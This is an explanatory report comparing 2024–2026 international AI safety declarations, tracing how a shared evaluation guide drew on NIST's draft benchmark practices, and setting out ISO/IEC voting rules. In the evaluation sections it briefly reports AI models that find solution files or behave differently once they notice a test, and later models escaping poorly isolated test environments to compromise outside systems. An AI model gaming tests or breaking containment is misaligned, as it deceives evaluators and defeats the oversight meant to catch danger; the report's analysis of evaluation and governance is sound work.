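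The only commitment that policymakers make without developers or researchers is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. On liability for large-scale damage, they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that make responsibilities clear. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, and left out the qualifiers on outside evaluation. News coverage of declarations often has these problems, so it is safer to code from the official text.

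### Dating the copy and the list of signatories

Even the official copies of the declaration differ. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French presidency, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The same sentence in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification". The difference doesn't change anyone's duties, because the word appears in a summary of the discussion and not in a commitment. But Canada's copy doesn't support a claim that Canada agreed in Paris on the urgency of verification.

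The lists of signatories differ more:

| List | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten | Four organisations |
| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same ten, without Sakana AI | None |

A Dutch official may have copied the wrong list. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France plus the eight whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency's attendance list in ABC Color. Three countries joining overnight would also explain the difference, since according to the Canadian page the statement is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated. However, both governments present their lists as the leaders who signed on 9 November.

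The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since countries that joined late would probably have been at the meeting anyway. Two reports also count against the longer list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the Finnish president confirmed his country's support for the declaration, whereas the British government confirmed only that its prime minister had taken part. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Neither report proves that Britain or Japan didn't sign. Until their governments confirm that they did, it is accurate to say only that the Dutch government listed them as signatories on 10 November 2026.

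Sakana AI's absence is harder to explain, and neither list gives a reason for it. The company may have withdrawn, or somebody may have left it out by accident.

There are also two Paris texts. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* is about the statement of February 2025, which about 60 countries signed. Britain refused to sign because it said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. A claim about "what Britain signed in Paris" therefore needs to give the year as well as the day.

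### Comparison with the September call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is much shorter and contains three demands. Its main verb is "call for", so the leaders who signed it are mostly asking other people to act.

The leaders' demand that companies accept mandatory testing before deployment is closer to a testing requirement than anything in the Paris text, because it specifies when testing must happen and mentions evaluators' access without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the word "mandatory" is odd, because the leaders address the demand to companies, which can't make anything mandatory for their competitors. The leaders also don't promise to legislate at home, where many of them could at least propose a law.

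The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. Since the signatories lead governments themselves, this comes close to a promise, although it has no date. In their third demand, they ask member states only to "explore" creating a UN institution, whose tasks would include convening states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times points out that the call doesn't define those thresholds. According to the same report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an institution.

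The call's terms are therefore stronger than those of the Paris declaration. Companies have signed the declaration, but none has promised to meet the call's terms. The United States and China signed neither document.

The September signatories are also easy to miscount. The Finnish page lists 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission. A reader would get 21 countries by subtracting the Commission from the 22 names and overlooking that Finland appears twice.

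### What Seoul and Hiroshima produced

The Paris signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and a few more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models during development and before release, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

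That deadline made the Seoul text unusually easy to check. Of the twelve companies in METR's count, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies in 2023, so those weren't a result of Seoul. Several others, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, published frameworks within days of the deadline. Seoul's most likely effect was to get companies without a framework to write one.

The frameworks let each company choose its own thresholds and decide how much outsiders would take part. They were also easy to change. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, by the French AI safety group CeSIA, describes how Anthropic dropped its flagship promise not to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were adequate. Olson argued in 2025 that governments should turn the commitments from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits into requirements to test before deployment and share the results.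 The European Union has since acted on its own, through a code of practice attached to its AI Act, but the 2024 Seoul text is still voluntary.

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it produced a code of conduct with eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. They include testing before and after release, partly by independent outsiders, and supporting international technical standards. The code sets no pass mark for the tests and no penalty for developers who don't follow it.

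Its practical product is a reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. A reader can compare what two companies say about outside testing, which was hard to do before, but the process doesn't include a check on whether their answers are true.

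### The White House accord

Eight days after the September call, Donald Trump, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

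The accord uses firm verbs to describe its four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to "implement" internal controls, "empower" an internal team to check them, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and "designate" an independent board committee to receive the reports. Both the internal team and the board committee must make sure problems get fixed, so a bad finding has at least some consequence.

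The audit is weak because the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company builds a monitor that reliably catches only the clumsiest hacking attempts, the auditor can report that it works as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to test what the model can do.

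Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to establish standards and best practices but have no deadline for doing so. An executive order issued alongside the accord gives the US government 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence".

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris declaration. For them, each text partly fills the other's gaps, since the declaration covers evaluation of the model and the accord covers audits of the controls. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the declaration.

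### The five texts compared

The rows of this table are the seven parts of a verification requirement.

| Part | Seoul, May 2024 | Hiroshima code and OECD reports, 2023–25 | September call, 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Frontier models | Advanced AI systems and company practices | Frontier models before deployment | The company's own controls | Frontier models throughout their life |
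| Method | Each company's own | General advice on testing | Left to common standards | Left to company meetings | Left to a common framework |
| Threshold | Each company's own | None | None for release | Controls work "as intended" | Whatever national authorities require |
| Checker | Mostly the company | The company reports on itself | Qualified independent evaluators | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Independent evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities |
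| Access | Unspecified | Unspecified | Enough to assess risks | Unspecified | In line with existing arrangements |
| Evidence | Published safety framework | Published questionnaire answers | Shared incident reports | Reports to the board committee | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Consequence | No development or deployment above the threshold | None | None | The company fixes the problem | None |

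None of the five texts contains a complete requirement. The Seoul text, the oldest that companies signed, has the most serious consequence, and neither of the 2026 texts that companies signed repeats it. Since 2024, governments and companies have become more specific about outside evaluators and published findings, but not about which result should stop a release.

### Whether methods should come before rules

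Stanciuc's article on the Paris signing reported CeSIA's objection that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The group had given its reasons in an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, where it predicted that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. CeSIA wants an international agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would set common red lines and verify that developers respect them. The September call proposes only that UN member states explore something similar.

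The other side argues that binding rules need tested methods first. ABC Color reports that the French presidency's case for the Paris text is that it brings together company commitments to a coordinated international response for the first time. The clearest argument for testing methods before making rules binding comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who didn't sign in Paris. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he proposed in July 2026 that developers voluntarily give a new standards body up to 30 days with each model before release. Once the assessment proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it to enter the US market. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose companies signed in Paris, welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose company also signed, wanted a federal agency with legal power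 to block unsafe models, so the signatories don't all agree on how long rules should wait.

The argument for agreeing on methods first has some merit, because a legal threshold such as the 5% limit on network takeovers means little without an agreed way to measure it. But if binding rules are to come second, somebody has to say what will trigger them. Hassabis named a condition, although he did not say who would judge whether the assessment was robust. The White House accord's signatories said only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Paris declaration includes no step towards binding rules, and it sets no date for the framework or the repository, so nobody can say when either is late.

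CeSIA is right about the Paris text as written. The declaration does not oblige any government to use the shared format and methods in a law, though it would have been useful if a government later did so.

### What later texts owe to these declarations

Two links to earlier declarations are documented. The OECD built its reporting framework to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct, so the framework exists because of the code and takes its subject matter from it. Some companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, tied their 2025 safety frameworks to the promise they had made in Seoul. This is evidence that the promise influenced their decision to publish, but not that it led to the thresholds in the frameworks, because other companies were already using capability thresholds before the summit.

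The Paris signatories say the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the September call "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", but they don't connect any of these earlier texts to a particular clause.

The clause on evaluators is the best candidate. The September call has "qualified evaluators" and the Paris declaration has "qualified independent evaluators", the dates fit, and five of the six states on the first Paris list had signed the call. But the wording isn't distinctive, and it could have come from elsewhere. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter three days before the call, in response to company chiefs who had already asked for outside evaluators. TechCentral reports that AI chiefs had also pitched world leaders on regulation at the G7 summit in Évian in June, which the Paris signatories also credit. Because of these other possible sources, the grade for this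 clause is unshown.

The Paris text leaves out the distinctive parts of the September call, testing before deployment and sufficient access. Companies may have resisted them once they were negotiating too, or France, which hadn't signed the call, may have started from a different draft, but it's impossible to tell without seeing the drafts.

The White House accord has also not been shown to have influenced the Paris declaration. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, and both include a request for independent oversight inside companies, but the Paris signatories did not list the accord, then less than six weeks old, among the work they were building on. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration names ISO, IEC or any other body that would write formal standards. If a committee publishes a standard for testing frontier models in 2028, a minister may well say that it puts the Paris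 declaration into practice. That claim would need support from a comment record or a project proposal, because almost anything the committee wrote would fit the phrase "common technical standards".

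## Tracing a test method from national guidance into a shared text

In July 2026, four months before the Paris declaration, NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, published a guide to one kind of testing. The guide cites many of its sources, so readers can trace large parts of it to particular governments, and above all to an American draft.

### The network and its new name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has its own seat and also shares the EU's. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the network.

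UK AISI coordinates the network this year. Its February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, links the network's change of name in December 2025 to a new focus on the science of evaluation. American politics may also have played a part. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Trump administration took "safety" out of its own institute's name in 2025, and later out of the name of a consortium through which companies and universities contribute to NIST's work. But Australia, Canada and Singapore still call their institutes AI safety institutes, and neither the post nor the article mentions an American request, so US influence on the network's name has not been shown.

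### Testing models together

Before the network wrote shared guidance, its members tested models together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The same nine members then tested AI agents, which are systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

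The two Australian pages date from February and July 2025, but the department revised both in June 2026, which is why they use the name that the network adopted in December 2025.

The department says the agent exercise was mainly about improving test methods rather than ranking models. The methods need attention first because scoring errors can look like differences in safety. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. Two institutes count refusals with the same software, which recognises 98% of the English refusals but only 80% of the Swahili ones. They will report refusal rates of 88% in English and 72% in Swahili, so the model will appear much less safe in Swahili even though the whole difference comes from the scoring.

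An evaluator who checks only an agent's final answer can miss what the agent did to reach it. For example, an agent asked to add up a company's unpaid bills might produce the right total after emailing the customer list to a stranger.

### NIST's draft

On 30 January 2026, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, and an evaluation is automated if software does the scoring, often using another language model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and says they reflect CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with American AI organisations. Adoption is voluntary, and the public could comment until 31 March.

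Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the main advice. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, whether a benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy, and how they will use the result. They should also report how uncertain a score is and think hard before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers.

NIST adapted the draft's definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary standard, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In this case, the documented influence runs from standards bodies to a government.

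The Princeton researchers also thought the draft relied too heavily on accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. An average success rate of 70% doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same identifiable jobs every time, which its owner can plan for, or on different jobs each time, which is much harder to manage.

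In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-rights organisations asked NIST to add tests for discrimination. For high-stakes uses, they also wanted benchmarks supplemented with human review, adversarial testing and field trials. When the NFHA tested models that recommend houses to buyers, people checking the raw data found failures that the automated scoring had missed.

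### The February consensus

CAISI hosted the network's members and people from industry in San Diego in December 2025. On 13 February 2026, the network published eight points of consensus and five open questions.

Most of the eight points are hard to dispute. UK AISI lists clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks, estimates of uncertainty, a separate description of each evaluation and headline findings that non-specialists can understand. It also says evaluators should match their methods to their purpose, since measuring a model's best performance differs from measuring what ordinary users will get. Finally, it says evaluations should account for language and culture, because safeguards may work differently across them.

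The open questions are more contentious. One is how much evaluators should reveal about their methods when the same details could help someone misuse a model.

On the same day, NIST claimed that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. NIST also says that CAISI takes part in the network partly to further American interests. The British post doesn't mention the draft. The members met in San Diego in December and NIST published the draft in January, so CAISI may have brought its ideas to the meeting or picked them up there. The points are also so general that several institutes could have suggested them independently. The draft quite plausibly influenced the consensus, but this hasn't been shown.

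### What the July guide asks evaluators to do

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Such an evaluator might want to know whether a model understands network security well enough to help an attacker.

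She first defines the construct, the exact ability she means to measure. "Cyber capability" is too vague to test, so she narrows it to "answering written questions about weaknesses in company networks", which also limits what she can claim afterwards. A NIST post on open measurement questions gives a similar example, in which evaluators claim to have measured mathematical reasoning but their benchmark measured accuracy on maths problems, which may not be the same thing.

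Next she chooses a benchmark, reading some of the questions herself if she can. She avoids one that is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too well for it to separate them. She also considers contamination, because if a model was trained on the questions, a high score may show only that it has seen them before. Keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk.

To compare two models, an evaluator has to decide what to hold constant. The network distinguishes how evaluators score answers from how they get the model to generate them. Scoring should always be the same. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

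Scoring includes the rule for combining several attempts at a question. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently of its other attempts. Its average score over many attempts is 10%. If at least one success in ten attempts counts as a pass, it passes 65% of the time. If most of the ten attempts have to succeed, it almost never passes. Two institutes could therefore run identical tests on the same model and report very different results, so the network wants them to document the rule they used.

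Evaluators should keep full logs, including those of any language model that judged the answers, and record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. They should start with small runs to catch bugs. The guide describes several faults to look for in the logs, such as a model finding the solution file or behaving differently after noticing signs of a test.

A provider may also serve a degraded copy of the model, perhaps compressed to save money. The network's advice for detecting this is weak. The network tells evaluators to run a small exploratory set, of perhaps two to five questions, and see whether their results broadly agree with published scores. Suppose the intact model answers 60% of questions correctly and the degraded one 40%. With four questions, the intact model gets at least two right 82% of the time, but the degraded one does so 52% of the time. The check would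 catch little besides a completely broken copy.

### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, settings and tools to bring out abilities that a trained model has but may not show by default. A developer could make a dangerous model look harmless by testing it badly, and an outside evaluator with little time might do the same by accident.

The opposite error is to keep adjusting prompts and settings until the score is inflated. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator uses an exploratory set for first experiments and a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, to try out prompts and settings. She keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final score.

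A tester with a 200-question benchmark might use 4 questions for exploration, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final evaluation. Suppose she skipped this split and tried 20 equally good prompts on the final 49 questions, each with a true success rate of 60%. If the scores varied independently, the best would average about 73% by chance, so reporting it would overstate the true rate by about 13 points.

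The split makes the score less precise, however. For a model with a true success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points when 49 questions count towards the score, and 7 when all 200 do. The network notes in a footnote that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark should probably give a larger share to the final set, or find more questions.

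Elicitation also affects what evaluators can conclude about safety from a result. The network asks them to record whether the developer's safeguards were on. Testing with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures something closer to what a customer, or someone using a customer's stolen password, would get.

### The NIST and network texts side by side

In this table, the headings in the NIST column come from NIST's announcement, the four principles come from the Princeton comment, and the rest comes from Smith.

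| Subject | NIST draft, January 2026 | Network guide, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First part | "defining evaluation objectives and select benchmarks" | "Defining evaluation objectives and selecting evaluations" |
| Second part | "implementing and running evaluations" | "Implementing and running evaluations" |
| Third part | "analyzing and reporting results" | None |
| Principles for designing a test | Comparability, external validity, cost control, performance optimization | Comparability, external validity, cost control |
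| Link between benchmark and construct | Direct measure or proxy | Direct measure, related concept or predictor of real outcomes |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
| Looking up answers | Internet access is a consequential decision | Disable internet access unless it is essential |

External validity, in the fourth row, means that test results also hold in real use. The table alone would be only moderately good evidence that the guide drew on NIST AI 800-2, since any guide to testing might begin with objectives and end with results. But the network also names the NIST document ten times in the main text. It says that the guide "builds on" existing documents, most notably this one, and that NIST's draft guided the design principles.

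The network's list omits performance optimization, but a separate subsection covers the principle under the name "capability elicitation". The network says the two terms mean the same thing. It doesn't explain why it preferred "capability elicitation", which is common among evaluators and had already appeared in the title of a British post in 2025.

The Princeton researchers had asked NIST for a fifth principle, reliability. The network didn't adopt it, although the guide refers readers to the researchers' paper on agent reliability. The guide also contains none of the discrimination tests that NFHA requested. One reason may be that work on the guide was under way before most of the comments arrived. Every access date in its bibliography is 27 March 2026, four days before NIST stopped taking comments. Those dates aren't fully reliable, though, because one is for a Singaporean document dated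 20 May, after it was supposedly accessed.

### Grading each link

| Content of the July guide | Possible source | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design principles | NIST AI 800-2 | Named in that passage | Documented |
| Three-way split of questions | UK elicitation protocol | Named in that passage | Documented |
| Advice on repeated trials and automated judges | Singapore's testing starter kit | Named beside each point | Documented |
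| Opening passage on objectives | February consensus | Nearly identical wording and an announced plan | Documented |
| Checklist for construct validity | Academic research | One odd word and a bibliography entry | Unshown |
| Validity of results | EU Code of Practice | A footnote on what the Code requires | Unshown |
| Any practice | The joint testing exercises | None cited | Unshown |

The references to Singapore's starter kit only point readers to more detail, which is weaker evidence of influence than crediting the kit as the source of an idea. But each reference is attached to specific advice, such as running a small trial first to limit costs, so they meet the rule for documented influence.

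The guide's opening passage on objectives is nearly identical to text in the February consensus post. Of the 47 five-word sequences in the 51-word passage, 42 (89%) also appear in the post, including an unbroken run of 44 words. The only change is that a "reason" for testing has become a "well-defined reason". UK AISI had also said in February that it would lead work later in the year to turn the members' shared learning into fuller guidance. This shows that the network took the passage from the February post, but not who first wrote it, since it could have come from an older text.

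The checklist for construct validity is harder to trace. The guide defines "construct" and uses it elsewhere, but the checklist uses "phenomenon", which the guide never defines, so somebody may have copied the items from another document. The obvious candidate is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean and colleagues, a 2025 paper on construct validity in benchmarks and the first entry in the guide's bibliography. But the checklist doesn't cite the paper, so the link is unconfirmed.

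In a footnote, the network says that an appendix to the EU Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but it doesn't say that it took anything from the Code. Scientists cared about all three long before language models existed, so it is more likely that both texts drew on a common source than that the network took these criteria from the Code.

None of the bibliography's 27 entries is a report on the joint testing exercises. The members had also agreed in February that evaluations should consider different languages, and nine of them had run an exercise on the subject, but the guide contains no practice for this. The United States isn't listed as a participant in either exercise, but its draft influenced the guide more visibly than any other text.

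The bibliography includes three NIST publications, three posts from the British institute, two Singaporean documents and one from the European Commission. It includes nothing published by the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya or South Korea. Those governments may have changed the drafts a great deal, but the bibliography wouldn't show that.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide wouldn't be enough to carry out the invented test in which a model tries to take over 40 company networks. That is an agent test, because the model has to use tools over many steps. It also tests whether the safeguards can stop the attack. The network excludes both kinds from the guide, along with several others:

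- Safeguard or red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses. A developer may rely on safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model, and only tests like these show how easily someone can get round them.
- Agent evaluations. A model that answers questions about hacking correctly may still be unable to break in anywhere, and an agent may succeed by trial and error at something that the model explains badly.
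- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. They matter most for loss of control, where the concern is what a capable model does when nobody has asked it to do harm.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with a model and without it, for instance with an internet search. Without that comparison, an evaluator can't say how much the model adds to what criminals could already do.
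- Expert assessments of professional skill, and open-world evaluations, a newer approach that the guide mentions only briefly.

The guide also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret results. Interpretation matters a great deal for a rule on frontier models, because somebody has to decide which score is too dangerous. Of the seven parts of a verification requirement, the guide gives detailed help with the method and the evidence. It sets no threshold or consequence and doesn't explain how an evaluator should get access to a model.

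Tests can also create danger themselves. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They were responding partly to cases in which models had escaped from poorly isolated environments and compromised outside systems. The network's guide tells evaluators to isolate test environments carefully, but it presents this as a way to prevent cheating, and an evaluator running agent tests would need much more than this advice.

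### Whether later guidance fills the gaps

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists posts by individual members on questions left open in February. The Canadian government's post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, mentions one more, by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. Together, the posts directly address four of the five questions.

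| Question left open in February | Later post |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how harm could happen? | The EU AI Office's post, which the Canadian one cites on choosing risks to test |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France: find out which decision the test will inform, then start with a light test |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help misuse or spoil the test |
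| How flexible should report templates be? | No separate post; Canada says they must stay flexible |
| How should evaluators test a whole system and not just the model? | Singapore: build realistic conditions, and measure the outcome and how the system reached it |

The Canadian post is most useful for interpreting results. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Another model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. This warning is sensible, but overlap is only a rough test. If both models answered the same 100 questions, comparing them question by question is better. Even then, a confidence interval measures only how precise a score is, not whether a model with that score is safe to release.

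NIST has filled other gaps with its own guidance. NIST's *New Report* announced AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 200-2, on building custom evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The network hasn't adopted either document as shared guidance.

UK AISI said in July that the network's members would agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents' capabilities, but no document setting these out seems to have appeared by November. The members therefore have a shared text on question-and-answer tests, but apparently not yet on tests of agents, which matter most for cyberattacks or loss of control.

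### Does guidance matter if nobody has to follow it?

The 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments by industry aren't enough. Guidance for evaluators is even weaker than a commitment, because nobody has promised to follow it. Developers can refuse access to evaluators who use the network's method. Evaluators can also claim to follow the guide while ignoring its inconvenient parts, since much of it is only phrased as things to "consider".

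People who write guidance reply that others adopt it without being legally required to. The best evidence is how institutes treat each other's work. The network built on NIST's draft within six months, before the final version existed, and ISED then described its own proposals as consistent with both documents. Software may spread the practices further. The network recommends two free testing tools, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore, which handle errors and record results in a standard way, so an evaluator who uses either one will follow part of the guide even without reading it.

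There is less evidence about buyers. NIST says sound evaluation practices can inform decisions about buying AI systems, and the network says governments and businesses need good evaluators. Neither names a purchaser that has written the method into a contract. A published tender that cites the method would be stronger evidence than more statements like these.

Guidance can also gain force through standards committees, and NIST already has a route to them. It prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to private-sector standards bodies as a starting point. In 2025 NIST asked for comments on an outline for a zero draft about AI testing, which it intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a group within NIST's consortium will develop such drafts for submission. Outsiders may find that work hard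 to follow because, according to FedScoop, NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Singapore has a more direct route through its own testing proposal in ISO/IEC.

The objection is right about the July guide so far. The guide binds nobody, and there is no public evidence yet that a buyer or a standards committee has adopted it. It could still influence a later standard, but that influence would be hard to separate from NIST's. If a future ISO/IEC standard lists comparability, external validity and cost control, those principles could have come directly from NIST. If the standard uses the three-way split with the network's percentages, that would suggest a source other than NIST, but the source could be the British delegation as easily as the network.

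## Counting the votes a coalition needs in ISO and IEC

Before any of the network's guidance could become an ISO/IEC standard, a national body or another permitted proposer would have to put it forward, experts would have to draft it, and enough countries would have to vote for it. The rules for this process are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), SC 42's parent committee, the new edition took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements.

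### From proposal to publication

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members explore a subject that isn't ready for a project | The committee | 24 months to become a proposal |
| Proposal | A proposer submits a scope and a first draft or outline | Participating members, by vote | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | The working group, by consensus | Set for each project |
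| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | The chair, who judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | All national bodies, by vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | The ISO and IEC offices | 6 weeks |

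Some projects skip stages. The chair can omit the committee stage if the experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. After the proposal, a Technical Specification needs only the preparatory stage and one eight-week ballot. A national body with no expert in the working group might then have no formal chance to comment until the vote.

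National bodies choose how far to take part in each committee. Participating members have to vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive documents, comment and attend meetings, but vote only on enquiry drafts and final drafts. National bodies that haven't joined the committee can vote on those drafts too. A participating member that misses a main ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it doesn't respond satisfactorily within four weeks. A coalition that fills a committee with allies who don't care about the subject may soon lose them as participating members.

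One national body provides the secretariat, which prepares documents, compiles comments and nominates the chair. Convenors run the working groups. Each project has a leader and sometimes a separate editor, who updates the text on the group's instructions. All these people must set aside their national positions, and experts appointed by national bodies take part in a personal capacity. A scientist from a government testing institute can therefore help draft a standard without formally speaking for the government.

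Liaison organisations can comment but not vote. Those in category A can also propose new projects and supply experts to lead them. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and ITU in this category for SC 42, but not NAAIMES. NAAIMES would have to be a legal entity to join. Category C doesn't require this, but its members take part in only one working group and can't propose or lead projects.

### Who casts a country's vote

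ANSI, the private association that votes for the United States, takes its position on SC 42 matters from a domestic committee whose participants in 2024 included IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is also private, a company with a royal charter that the government recognises as the national standards body. China's member, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), is a state agency.

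A British minister who signs a declaration can't simply order BSI to vote for a matching standard, though a Chinese minister would presumably find it easier to direct China's national body. The Directives require every national body to take account of all relevant domestic interests, but they don't specify how a state agency should weigh its own government's view against the others.

China's domestic AI subcommittee, also called SC42, met in April 2026 to review ten draft standards on AI chips and computing (SESEC, *SAC SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates*, 2026). A reader could easily mistake this for a decision by the international committee.

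### The approval rules

| Decision | Whose votes count | What approval needs |
|---|---|---|
| New proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds in favour, and at least five supporters that nominate experts |
| Technical Specification | Participating members | Two-thirds in favour |
| Full standard, at enquiry and approval | Participating members for the first test, all national bodies for the second | Two-thirds in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |

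In committees with at least 17 participating members, such as SC 42, at least five of the countries that vote for a proposal must also offer experts. A proposal backed by 40 countries fails if only four of them offer experts, although the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find a fifth.

Abstentions don't count in any of these votes. A vote against a proposal counts only if it comes with a written justification, and a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A bloc that opposes a draft for political reasons therefore has to find technical reasons as well.

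### The sum for 40 members

If all 40 participating members vote on a Technical Specification and none abstains, approval by two-thirds takes 27 votes, so 14 votes against will block it.

A full standard must also pass the second test, which allows no more than a quarter of the votes to be against. If only the 40 national bodies vote, the draft passes with 10 votes against and fails with 11. If 12 observers or outsiders also vote in favour, the total rises to 52 and the draft can pass with 13 against. The blocking group then needs 14 members, the same number as for the Technical Specification.

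Votes from outside the committee can also help the opponents. If 32 participating members vote for a standard and eight vote against, it has 80% support in the committee. If five outsiders also vote against it, 13 of the 45 votes, or 29%, are negative and the standard fails.

### The sum for SC 42

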